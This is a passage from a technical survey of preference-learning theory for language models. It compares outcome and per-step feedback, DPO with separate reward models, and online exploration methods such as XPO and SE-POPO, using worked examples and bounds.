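They also prove an exponential gap between outcome feedback and per-step feedback for tasks in which success requires every step to be right. Any learner that sees only final outcomes may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with good per-step coverage. For example, in a task with 20 steps and two options at each, one of them correct, random attempts succeed about once in a million, and until one does, every outcome is a failure. Comparing failed attempts doesn't help, because they are equally bad and the preference label is random. If someone marked each step right or wrong, a single attempt would reveal all 20 correct choices.

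This is consistent with the earlier argument that step rewards can't help with text in the worst case, because each mark here records whether a step is correct, not its share of the total reward. A failed attempt has a total reward of 0 even if 19 of its steps were correct, so the 19 marks are additional information that someone had to provide. Methods that learn per-token rewards from comparisons divide the total among the steps, which could not produce these marks.

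The size of the gap also depends on the policy that generates the attempts. If that policy gets each step right 90% of the time, about 12% of its attempts succeed, so the learner needs about eight attempts on average to see a success. Eight is also the approximate per-response coverage coefficient of a policy that always succeeds.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves another exponential gap, for a learner that chooses its own trajectories. The problem has only two steps and known transitions, and each step's reward is a generalised linear function of $d$ features (a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve). About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough if the learner sees the reward of each step, but the number grows exponentially in $d$ if it sees only the total.

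Such a gap can arise when rewards at different steps cancel. Suppose the first step's reward rises with some quantity $z$ and the second step's reward falls by the same amount, except when $z$ is unusually large. Nearly every trajectory then has the same total reward, although either step's reward alone would reveal $z$. If $z$ measures how closely the learner's choice aligns with an unknown direction in 100 dimensions, and the rewards fail to cancel only when the cosine of the angle between the two exceeds 1/2 in absolute value, fewer than one random choice in 100,000 will produce a different total.

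The exponential bound in *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) does not establish a gap of this kind, because it covers only tests that use final outcomes alone, while the learner that the paper defines also observes every intermediate state. The bound's central assumption is that later steps blur the effects of earlier ones. In one of the paper's examples, a million outcomes are enough to evaluate a step up to about 110 steps before the end. At that distance, the same assumptions imply that a bad step changes the chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, so mistakes too early to detect have almost no effect on success.

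### Where step labels could come from

Labellers could in principle compare next tokens instead of finished responses, for example by choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney" after "The capital is". Zhan and colleagues analyse comparisons like this, assuming that labellers judge each action by the total reward it would lead to if every later choice were the best possible. The number of comparisons needed then depends on the range of the advantage, which can be much smaller than the range of total rewards. But labellers would have to foresee the best continuation of every option. The analysis also requires comparisons at every step and assumes that near-ties for the best action are rare.

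The policy itself is a cheaper source of step labels. It can complete an unfinished response several times, and the average score of the completions estimates the value of that state. This requires generated responses and queries to a reward source instead of extra human labels. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, is a valid step reward. For text, using this reward is again potential-based shaping, as in TDPO. Errors in the estimated advantages carry over to the final policy, multiplied by factors that depend on length and coverage.

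They also prove that using the expected final score as each token's reward, without subtracting the value of the state before it, can produce the wrong policy. Suppose the current policy opens with $a$ and finishes with a total of 0.6, the best possible after $a$. After $b$ it would finish with 0, although a better second token would give 1. Adding the expected scores gives $0.6+0.6=1.2$ for the response that starts with $a$, and $0+1=1$ for the better response that starts with $b$. Adding the advantages gives 0 and 0.4, which ranks the two responses correctly.

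## Separate reward models compared with rewards read off the policy

A DPO-trained policy gives an estimate of every token's advantage without requiring anyone to label steps or generate completions. The same comparisons could instead train a separate reward model for use in reinforcement learning. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that the separate reward model needs fewer comparisons than DPO on one specially built task.

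Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a separate reward model and reading rewards off the policy lead to the same final policy if the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy's log-ratios can express. The result assumes exact optimisation and a policy class that contains the best fit, and it holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. Any saving in comparisons must therefore come from a difference in what the two models can express or in how developers train them.

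### The target that a policy has to fit

DPO's formula for the best policy covers whole responses. Summing it over all the responses that continue from a token gives that token's probability:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\,\Big|\; s,a\right].$$

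The average is over the ways the reference policy would finish the response after token $a$. Splitting off the next token turns it into a recursion:

$$q^*(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ ends the response},\\[1ex] \beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid s_{t+1})\exp\!\big(q^*(s_{t+1},a')/\beta\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A reward model only has to fit $r$, while a DPO policy has to fit $q^*$ at every token, and $q^*$ also depends on what the reference policy is likely to write next. In the earlier two-token example, the average of $\exp(r)$ is 4 after a first $a$ and 1 after a first $b$, so the best policy starts with $a$ 80% of the time. If the labellers' preferences stayed the same but the reference policy followed $a$ with $b$ 90% of the time, the average after $a$ would fall to $0.1\times6+0.9\times2=2.4$, and the best policy would start with $a$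 only 71% of the time.

A simple reward can therefore become a complicated target. Suppose labellers care only whether a response names Canberra, which is worth 2 points, and $\beta$ is 1. A reward model needs only that one number, but $q^*$ depends on how the response opens. If the reference policy goes on to name Canberra 90% of the time after "The capital is" and 40% of the time after "Many people think", then $q^*$ is 1.91 after the first opening and 1.27 after the second.

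These values contain no information about people beyond what is already in $r$. Given the reward, a program can estimate them by generating responses, which is roughly what the reinforcement learning stage of the standard pipeline does. Training a separate reward model may therefore require fewer labels but more generated responses.

A complicated target doesn't always make the log-ratios worse at ranking responses. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, the log-ratio reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the policy could not generate a single correct route. The recursion suggests why the policy failed to generate one. If the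 reference policy almost never completes a correct route, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is nearly the same after every early step, so $q^*$ is almost flat there and the policy has little to learn from those steps.

### A two-token task with a sparse reward

In the task that Shi and colleagues build, a response consists of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. Each token has $d$ known features. The reward is

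$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\,w^\top\psi(a) + \beta\,e_1^\top\psi(a,b),$$

where only $k$ of the $d$ weights in $w$ are nonzero, and $e_1$ picks out the first feature of the second token. The second token's features are unusual:

$$\psi(a,b) = \psi(b) + \big(u^\top\psi(a)\big)\,e_1.$$

Here $u$ is dense, meaning most of its entries can be nonzero. Every comparison is between two responses that each repeat a single token, such as $aa$ and $bb$. Both learners start with the correct weights for the second token, so they only have to learn the $d$ weights $\theta$ for the first.

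The reward model gives the response $aa$ a total of $\beta(\theta+u+e_1)^\top\psi(a)$. This is correct when $\theta=w$, so the reward model must learn a sparse vector. The policy's probabilities for the second token must sum to one, and in this task normalising them subtracts $u^\top\psi(a)$ from the log-ratio. Up to a constant, the policy's total is therefore $\beta(\theta+e_1)^\top\psi(a)$. This is correct when $\theta=w+u$, so the policy must learn a dense vector.

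The rest of the proof uses results on sparse estimation from Yao, He and Gastpar (2025). *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* measures the squared error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the compared pairs. With $d$ unknown weights and $n$ comparisons, the best possible error is of order $d/n$. If only $k$ weights matter, the learner has to estimate those $k$ weights and work out which ones they are. Identifying them adds to the numerator only the logarithm of the number of possible sets of $k$ weights, so the best possible error is of order $k\log(d/k)/n$.

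Theorem 10 of Shi and colleagues applies this to the two-token task:

- With a sparse estimator, the reward model's error is at most of order $k\log d/n$ with high probability.
- Maximum likelihood gives the DPO policy an error of at most order $d/n$.
- For any estimator of the DPO policy, the worst-case expected error is at least of order $d/n$, once $n$ is of order $d^2$ or more (ignoring logarithms).

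### The size of the saving

For a realistic value of $k$, Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues, who trained only the last layer of a reward model on 2,048 fixed features from Llama-3.2-1B. They used $\ell_1$ regularisation, which penalises the size of the weights, and it left only 4.2% to 7.5% of them nonzero on two preference datasets. The table applies these percentages to a model with 4,096 features.

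| Share of features that matter | $k$ | $k\log d$ | Saving, $d/(k\log d)$ | Saving with the sharper $k\log(d/k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 172 | 1,431 | 2.9 times | 7.5 times |
| 7.5% | 307 | 2,555 | 1.6 times | 5.1 times |

So, ignoring constants, the theorem suggests that the reward model needs between a third and two thirds as many comparisons. The constants could easily matter more than this difference. In the sparse guarantee of Yao and colleagues, the constant is about 1,300 even when the weights and feature differences have norm at most 1.

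The percentages are also uncertain because they describe the fitted weights, not the true reward, and they rose with the amount of data. On both datasets, they went from below 5% with 800 comparisons to above 7% with 3,200. The penalty did raise accuracy on held-out comparisons, by at least 3% when only the last layer was trained and by 0.9% when the whole network was. But Yao and colleagues did not compare their reward models with DPO.

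### Limits of the theorem

The sparse estimator with the $k\log d/n$ guarantee has to try every possible set of $k$ features, which no computer could do for these numbers. Theorem 10 also covers a practical estimator with an $\ell_1$ penalty, but its guarantee is only of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. In the examples in the table, this is smaller than $d/n$ only below about 12,000 comparisons. The lower bound for DPO starts at around $d^2$, or 17 million. The theorem therefore never proves that the practical estimator beats DPO. (Yao and colleagues prove a rate of $k\log d/n$ for the $\ell_1$ estimator under an extra condition on the features. It would probably apply here after rescaling the features, but Shi and colleagues do not use it.)

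At 17 million comparisons, $d/n$ is already about 1/4,096, so the lower bound does not cover the dataset sizes at which a shortage of labels would hurt most.

A more basic problem is that the DPO learner could also use $u$, which appears in the second token's features. The policy needs those features to compute its probabilities. A learner could fit the sparse reward weights first and then add $u$, which would give DPO weights with the same error as the reward model's. The lower bound for "any estimator" therefore covers only estimators that don't use $u$, whereas the reward model's estimator does use it, since the features enter its loss directly. The theorem shows that a preference for sparse weights helps when the correct weights are sparse, and that changing from a reward to a policy can make them dense.

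Theorem 11 derives a gap in policy quality from these errors. The policy trained on the sparse reward falls short of the best one by at most order $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$, while the DPO policy can fall short by at least order $d^2/n$. The DPO bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows, and for the values in the table it is the smaller one beyond about 50 million comparisons. The formal statement requires about 140 million, so for these values, ignoring constants, the bounds don't establish a gap. The proof of the lower bound also chooses the vocabulary and the reference policy after the learner has made its estimate, so that most tokens have features pointing exactly along the learner's error.

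Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the parameterisation is specific, that the estimators are tailored to the task, and that the theorems do not directly extend to three or more tokens. The gap disappears in the plain linear model for whole responses, where $r(y)=\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(y)$ and the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\theta^\top\psi(y))$. Both approaches then estimate the same $\theta$, and DPO can use the same sparse estimator.

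### When one of the models is too weak

With unlimited comparisons, sample complexity no longer matters, but training a separate reward model and reading rewards off the policy can still give different results if either the reward model or the policy cannot represent its target. Shi and colleagues analyze the cases in which both, one or neither can.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Better final policy |
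|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal, and both are the best possible |
| Yes | No | Separate reward model, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Either; equal if both can express the same rewards |

The main example has three responses with rewards 1, 1 and 0, and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. The policy model is restricted so that the third response's log-ratio always lies halfway between the other two, up to a constant. Raising the first response above the third therefore pushes the second below the third. In DPO these effects cancel, so the policy never changes. With an accurate separate reward model, reinforcement learning can concentrate on one of the two good responses, for example by producing the first 87% of the time and the third 12% of the time. With a small enough penalty, this is much better than staying at one third each.

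If the reward model has the same restriction instead and the policy can take any form, the reward model's best fit is a constant, so reinforcement learning leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO learns the best policy, which with $\beta=1$ produces each good response 42% of the time and the bad one 16% of the time. This case could well arise in practice, because developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy. For example, InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion.

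Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that the example in which DPO never moves is degenerate and symmetric. In their own example, DPO makes the policy worse than the one it started from. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy can only take the form

$$\pi_\theta \;\propto\; \big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big).$$

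If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best one. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities of the three responses go from one third each to about 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. A different mix of comparisons would give a different policy, even with unlimited noise-free data about the same preferences. A proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the DPO loss so that the fitted reward is less constrained by what the policy can express.

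Online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the policy's own responses, helps in some of these cases. Shi and colleagues prove that it cannot close the gap in a version of their first example, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO's objective closer to the true one. But when the policy and reward models have the same restriction, online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and training with a separate reward model. When three responses have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, ordinary DPO produces the best one about 59% of the time, while online DPO reaches 87%, the most the policy model allows. Once the policy favours the best response, comparisons between the other two become rare and no longer limit how often it produces the best one.

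### Experiments with GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using three random seeds per experiment. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety and quality of responses.

An experiment tested the sample complexity claim by training DPO policies and separate reward models on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. One set of labels recorded which response was better overall, and the other recorded which was safer. The reward model used the same network as the policy, with a linear layer in place of the output layer. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward model did better than the log-ratio reward on both sets of labels.

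This agrees with the theorem's prediction but doesn't test its explanation, because neither model used a sparse estimator and nobody measured whether the true reward was sparse. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* describes the log-ratio reward's sensitivity to specific tokens, which could also explain the result. The two models also shared their training settings, except that the reward model trained on all 9,000 safety comparisons made six passes over the data instead of three. Shi and colleagues did not tune these settings extensively, and a learning rate that suits a reward model may not suit DPO.

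The other experiments compare online DPO with reinforcement learning on a reward model, using 10,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for evaluation. An existing harmlessness model serves as the true reward.

- **Both models strong.** Reinforcement learning used the true reward. Its advantage over online DPO grew as the researchers scaled the reward from 0.4 to 1 to 4. Their Theorem 2 predicts this, because online DPO's objective can move further from the true one as rewards get larger.
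- **Weak policy.** With the first half of the policy's layers frozen, reinforcement learning on the true reward beat online DPO.
- **Weak reward model.** The researchers trained only the last block and the linear layer of the reward model, and online DPO won.
- **Both weak.** Online DPO won again, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being too weak.

In the last two experiments, the reward model seems to have learned from the dataset's own safety labels, while online DPO learned from preferences computed with the same harmlessness model used to define success. Some of DPO's lead may therefore come from better labels. The reinforcement learning runs also replaced PPO with a regression loss on pairs of responses for stability.

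### Token rewards taken from a DPO policy

RTO and TGDPO take their token rewards from a policy trained with DPO on the existing comparisons. If such a policy needs more labels than a separate reward model to reach the same accuracy, these methods also need more labels, no matter how few responses they generate afterwards.

The harm from the extra error depends on how the method uses the rewards. In the main version of RTO, errors in the DPO policy change what PPO maximises. In the shaping-only version, they can slow learning but don't change the best policy.

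Developers can also get log-ratio rewards without DPO, by training a policy with reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. With perfect training, the policy's log-ratios are the advantages for that model's reward. In the two-token task, they would have the sparse estimator's error of order $k\log d/n$. This method requires a full round of reinforcement learning before the token rewards exist, so it would mainly be useful for training a second model.

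Here too, splitting the reward into tokens saves no labels. The reward model in Theorem 10 adds up token scores only to keep the comparison with the policy fair. A model that scored whole responses could save as many labels if its correct weights were equally sparse.

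## Proofs for learners that choose which responses to compare

DPO, FREEHAND and the version of RTO covered by its proof all learn from comparisons collected before training. If good responses are missing from those comparisons, labeling more pairs of the same kind cannot reveal them. An online learner collects new comparisons during training, usually of responses that its current policy generates. This helps only if the policy sometimes generates the missing responses.

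Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can take very long to happen by chance. They study online DPO, which in each round draws two responses from the current policy, asks for a label, and fits the next policy to all the comparisons so far. For any penalty weight $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a problem with only two possible responses in which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best penalised reward for $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. This is about 134,000 rounds for $\beta=0.01$ but only six for $\beta=0.05$, so the result matters mainly when the penalty is weak.

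For example, suppose the reference policy answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" once in 268,000 responses and with "Sydney" otherwise, and that the two answers have rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta=0.01$, always answering "Canberra" incurs a penalty of about 0.125, which leaves a net reward of 0.875, compared with about 0 for the reference policy. But at two responses per round, the first "Canberra" takes about 134,000 rounds to appear on average. Until then, both responses in every comparison are "Sydney", so the learner learns nothing.

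### Regret

Theorists usually measure an online learner by its regret, the total reward it gives up by not using the best policy from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^k)\big].$$

Here $\pi^k$ is the policy in round $k$, and $J$ is the expected total reward; some papers subtract the penalty from it. Each round uses one human comparison and two generated responses.

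A regret bound gives a sample complexity by averaging. If regret over $K$ comparisons is at most $C\sqrt K$, the average policy falls short by at most $C/\sqrt K$, so $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons bring the average shortfall down to $\varepsilon$. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 comparisons. At least one of the $K$ policies must be this good, but finding it may take extra data. The learner can instead pick one of them at random, which is as good as the average in expectation.

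Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, prove a lower bound on regret that holds however a learner chooses its comparisons. Regret here is the sum, over the learner's policies, of how far the best policy's chance of beating that policy exceeds one half. They assume the preference probability is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the two responses. Leaving out the terms for unknown transitions, which text does not need, every learner has regret of at least order $d\sqrt K$ on some problem. Their own algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors but is computationally inefficient. Both bounds depend on the number of features, but not on the length of the responses or on whether the features describe single tokens or whole responses.

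### An exploration term in the DPO loss

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, makes a small change to online DPO. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. After a labeller has compared them, it fits the next policy by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\pi(x_i,y_i^w)-\ell_\pi(x_i,y_i^l)\big]\Big) + \alpha\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\Big].$$

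The first term is the DPO loss. The second, with weight $\alpha>0$, pushes down the probability of the responses that the reference policy wrote.

The second term makes the learner optimistic, which means that it acts on the most favourable view of the world that still fits the data. To see why, recall that the log-ratios of the best policy sum to the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Rearranged, this says

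$$V^*(x) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) \quad\text{for every response } y.$$

In the two-token example, the difference is 0.916 for all four responses. For a policy still in training, $r(x,\tilde y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(x,\tilde y)$ therefore estimates the value that the policy implies for the prompt. Lowering $\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$ raises this estimate, so among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO favours the one that implies the highest value.

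Suppose that all the comparisons have been between $ba$ and $bb$, and that the votes split evenly. The labels give no information about $aa$ or $ab$. The second term makes $ba$ and $bb$ less likely, so the next policy generates $aa$ and $ab$ more often. The learner gains reward if these responses are good; otherwise, the new labels show that they are bad, and the policy after that drops them.

The guarantee for XPO (Theorem 3.1) assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that total rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The class $\Pi$ of candidate policies must contain the best penalised policy, and the log-ratio $\ell_\pi$ of any response under any candidate must lie between $-V_{\max}/\beta$ and $V_{\max}/\beta$. After $T$ comparisons, with high probability, the best policy found so far falls short by at most order

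$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ replaces the coverage coefficient used in offline bounds. The number of comparisons grows with $e^{4R_{\max}}$, which is much larger than the corresponding factor for FREEHAND when the reward range is wide. For a range of 4, the two factors are about 8.9 million and about 3,200.

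The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy that minimises the loss. The second term makes the loss non-convex, even for simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. They do not expect the method to work unchanged when transitions are random, as with search results, because the formula for $V^*(x)$ then fails for individual responses.

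In a small experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 29.4 on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark and 27.2 on Arena-Hard after three rounds of XPO, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 after online training without the exploration term. A preference model supplied the labels. Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so these gaps could be noise.

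### How large coverability can be

Coverage describes the data that a learner has. Coverability describes the best data that anyone could have. For a single prompt it is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\;\max_{y,\;\pi\in\Pi}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ can be any distribution over responses. Nobody has to collect data from $\mu$, and the reference policy doesn't enter the formula. The best choice makes $\mu(y\mid x)$ proportional to the highest probability that any candidate policy gives to $y$, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the sum of those highest probabilities over all responses. This makes it easy to calculate in simple cases:

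| Candidate policies | Coverability |
|---|---|
| Any policy over two responses | 2 |
| Any policy over 20 tokens, each $a$ or $b$ | $2^{20}$, about a million |
| Policies that write $a$ with the same probability at all 20 positions | At most 6.3 |
| Policies that raise each token's reference probability by at most 2%, over 500 tokens | At most about 20,000 |
| Any policy over six tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | More than $10^{28}$ |

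The first row applies to the "Canberra" problem above, which shows the advantage of deliberate exploration. The best policy gives "Canberra" up to 268,000 times its reference probability, but coverability is only 2, because a $\mu$ that gives each answer half the probability covers both.

For text in general, coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses. Like coverage, it has a per-step version, but Xie and colleagues note that the two versions are equal when the state is the whole text. Describing the response token by token therefore does not reduce the number of comparisons in their bound.

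Restricting the policies does help both token-level and response-level learners. In the third row, for example, the policies differ in only one number. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues replace coverability with a broader measure of how often the learner's predictions can be wrong on new responses. For linear rewards, this measure grows with the number of features instead of the number of responses.

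### Separate bounds for response rewards and token rewards

Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, proves one regret bound for a reward model that scores whole responses and another for a model that scores tokens. (This is not the Jia whose theorem on process and outcome supervision appeared earlier.) The algorithm, preference-based policy optimisation (PbPO), repeats two steps:

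1. Draw one response from the previous round's policy and one from an "enhancer" policy, and ask for a label. The algorithm picks the enhancer so that the two responses differ, on average, in features about which the earlier comparisons reveal least.
2. Keep every reward model that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. Choose the policy whose gain over the previous policy is largest in the worst case across these models.

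The response-level model is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the whole response. The token-level model has $d$ features for each token and a separate list of $d$ weights for each position. Up to logarithms, the regret bounds are

$$\underbrace{\kappa\, d\,\sqrt K}_{\text{response-level (Theorem 1)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\kappa\, d\,H^{3/2}\sqrt K}_{\text{token-level (Theorem 3)}}.$$

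$K$ is the number of comparisons and $H$ is the number of tokens in a response. The familiar exponential factor $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'(z)$ over all differences $z$ in total reward that are possible under the model. Both bounds also contain $B$, the largest norm of a weight vector. In the token-level model, this is the weight vector for one position.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the response-level learner needs on the order of $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, and the token-level learner needs on the order of $\kappa^2d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For responses of $H = 500$ tokens, the extra factor of $H^3$ is 125 million. Most of this gap comes from how the theorems set up the two models, so it is weaker evidence against token rewards than its size suggests.

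The token-level model has $dH$ unknown weights, while the response-level model has $d$. If we stack the features of all the tokens into one long list, the token-level model becomes a response-level model with $dH$ features. If every position shared the same weights, as in RTO's theorem, the token-level model would have only $d$ weights, applied to the summed features. Jia also proves lower bounds of order $\sqrt K$ times the number of unknown weights, which is $d\sqrt K$ for the response-level model and $dH\sqrt K$ for the token-level one.

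The value of $\kappa$ also differs between the two theorems. With $B=1$, two total rewards can differ by at most 2 in the response-level model, so $\kappa$ is about 9.5. In the token-level model, the total rewards of two six-token responses can differ by as much as 12, so $\kappa$ is about 163,000.

The token-level theorem has a higher power of $H$ than its proof requires. The last step of the proof bounds regret by a sum of two terms, one of order $\kappa dH\sqrt K$ and one of order $BdH^{3/2}\sqrt K$, and the theorem combines them by taking the larger factor from each. Since $\kappa$ is always larger than $B\sqrt H$, the first term is larger, and the number of comparisons grows with $H^2$ instead of the theorem's $H^3$.

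Even with matching assumptions, two upper bounds could not show which model is better, because the true regret under either model may be much lower than its bound. Each theorem also assumes that its own model can express the true reward. If a factual error matters more in the first sentence than in the last, and the $d$ response features cannot express this, the response-level learner may settle on the wrong policy. Its regret would then grow in proportion to $K$, which eventually exceeds any multiple of $\sqrt K$. The lower bounds don't show which model is better either, because they describe the hardest problem that each model allows, and the token-level model allows more problems.

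### Choosing opponents of similar quality

Comparisons with nearly certain outcomes cause the exponential factor. A learner with a fixed dataset can't avoid them, but an online learner can by pairing responses of similar quality. XPO, however, always takes the second response from the reference policy, so as the trained policy improves, its responses win almost every comparison.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes SE-POPO, which divides training into about $R_{\max}$ intervals. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference between two total rewards. Within an interval, the second response always comes from the same policy, the sampler. The policy that the interval produces becomes the sampler for the next one. The exploration term favours policies with a high predicted win rate against the sampler instead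 of a high predicted reward.

The proof relies on a lemma that bounds gaps in reward by gaps in win rate. If a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, then the gap between its reward and the best response's is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the gap between their win rates against that opponent. This factor grows linearly with $R_{\max}$ rather than exponentially. But the lemma requires a good opponent, and the first opponents are sampled from the reference policy, which may be poor.

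A poor sampler can still lead to a better one. Suppose total rewards run from 0 to 10 and the first sampler's responses have a reward of 0. The best response beats them 99.995% of the time. A policy that comes within five percentage points of this win rate beats the first sampler's responses 95% of the time, so its own responses have a reward of about 2.9. After two more such intervals, the sampler's responses have a reward of about 8.5. The best response now wins against them only 81% of the time, so the comparisons are informative.

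SE-POPO needs on the order of $dR_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The next table compares $R_{\max}^7$ with the exponential factor in XPO's bound and omits the rest of both bounds.

| Reward range | $R_{\max}^7$ (SE-POPO) | $e^{4R_{\max}}$ (XPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 8.9 million |
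| 10 | 10 million | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |

The theorem makes the restrictive assumption that the preference *probability* is a weighted sum of the $d$ features, while the other bounds for linear models assume that the *reward* is. If the reward is linear, the probability is a logistic curve applied to a weighted sum, and its complexity may be much greater than $d$. The 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues gives an upper bound on one standard measure of this complexity, in which $d$ is multiplied by the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and flattest slopes. For a reward range of 10, this square is about 30 million. SE-POPO's guarantee extends to other preference models through a similar measure, so the exponential factor could reappear in $d$.

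SE-POPO treats the whole response as a single action and leaves a token-level version to future work. One of its experiments supports the point about opponents. It compared two versions of online DPO, one that drew both responses from the current policy and one that drew one of them from the starting model. After the second round, both versions beat the starting model 87% of the time, but a reward model gave the first an average score of −3.35 and the second −4.09. Trained on comparisons with a weak opponent, the second policy had learned to beat that opponent but not to improve much further.

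### Faster rates from the penalty

Wu and colleagues, whose result for fixed datasets needs a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, prove a similar result for online learning. Their algorithm has no exploration term. In each round it fits a reward model, takes the exact best penalised policy for that model, and compares one of its responses with one from the reference policy. They too treat the response as a single action. With total rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after $T$ comparisons is at most of order

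$$e^{1/\beta}\,d_{\text{E}}\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward models and $d_{\text{E}}$ is their eluder dimension, a measure of how often a new comparison can still surprise the learner. Regret that grows with $\log T$ is much smaller than regret that grows with $\sqrt T$. This does not contradict the lower bound of order $d\sqrt K$, which concerns regret without a penalty. With the penalty, small errors in the reward cost very little.

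The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ arises because the learner relies on chance to explore. No candidate policy gives a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability, so the reference policy will eventually write any response that a candidate policy is likely to write. At $\beta=0.01$, this can take a very long time, as in the result about online DPO. According to Wu and colleagues, algorithms with an exploration bonus achieve logarithmic regret without this factor, but they have to solve a computationally demanding optimisation problem.

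Ignoring all other factors, $e^{1/\beta}/\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1/\varepsilon^2$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below $e^{-1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, the error must be below 0.000045 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far more precise than is needed in practice. At $\beta=1$ the threshold is 0.37, so the faster rate is useful there. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at $\beta=1$, with six possible responses. Without an exploration bonus, their algorithm's regret was only slightly higher than with one, but chance exploration was unlikely to fail under such a strong penalty.

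### Combining old and new comparisons

Collecting new comparisons requires labellers throughout training, but large sets of old comparisons already exist. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends XPO to use both. Its algorithm, HPO, fits each policy to all the new comparisons plus $\gamma$ comparisons drawn at random from the old dataset. Like XPO's analysis, HPO's uses a step-by-step decision process that has the token-level one as a special case.

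For linear rewards with $d$ features, Bose and colleagues state an error bound of order

$$R_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}},$$

where $T$ is the number of new comparisons, $\gamma$ is proportional to $T$, and $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of feature directions that the old data cover badly. If the old data covered 90 of 100 directions well, HPO would need a tenth as many new comparisons as it would without them. The paper contrasts this with lower bounds of order $\sqrt{d^2/n}$ for learners that have $n$ comparisons of only one kind, old or new.

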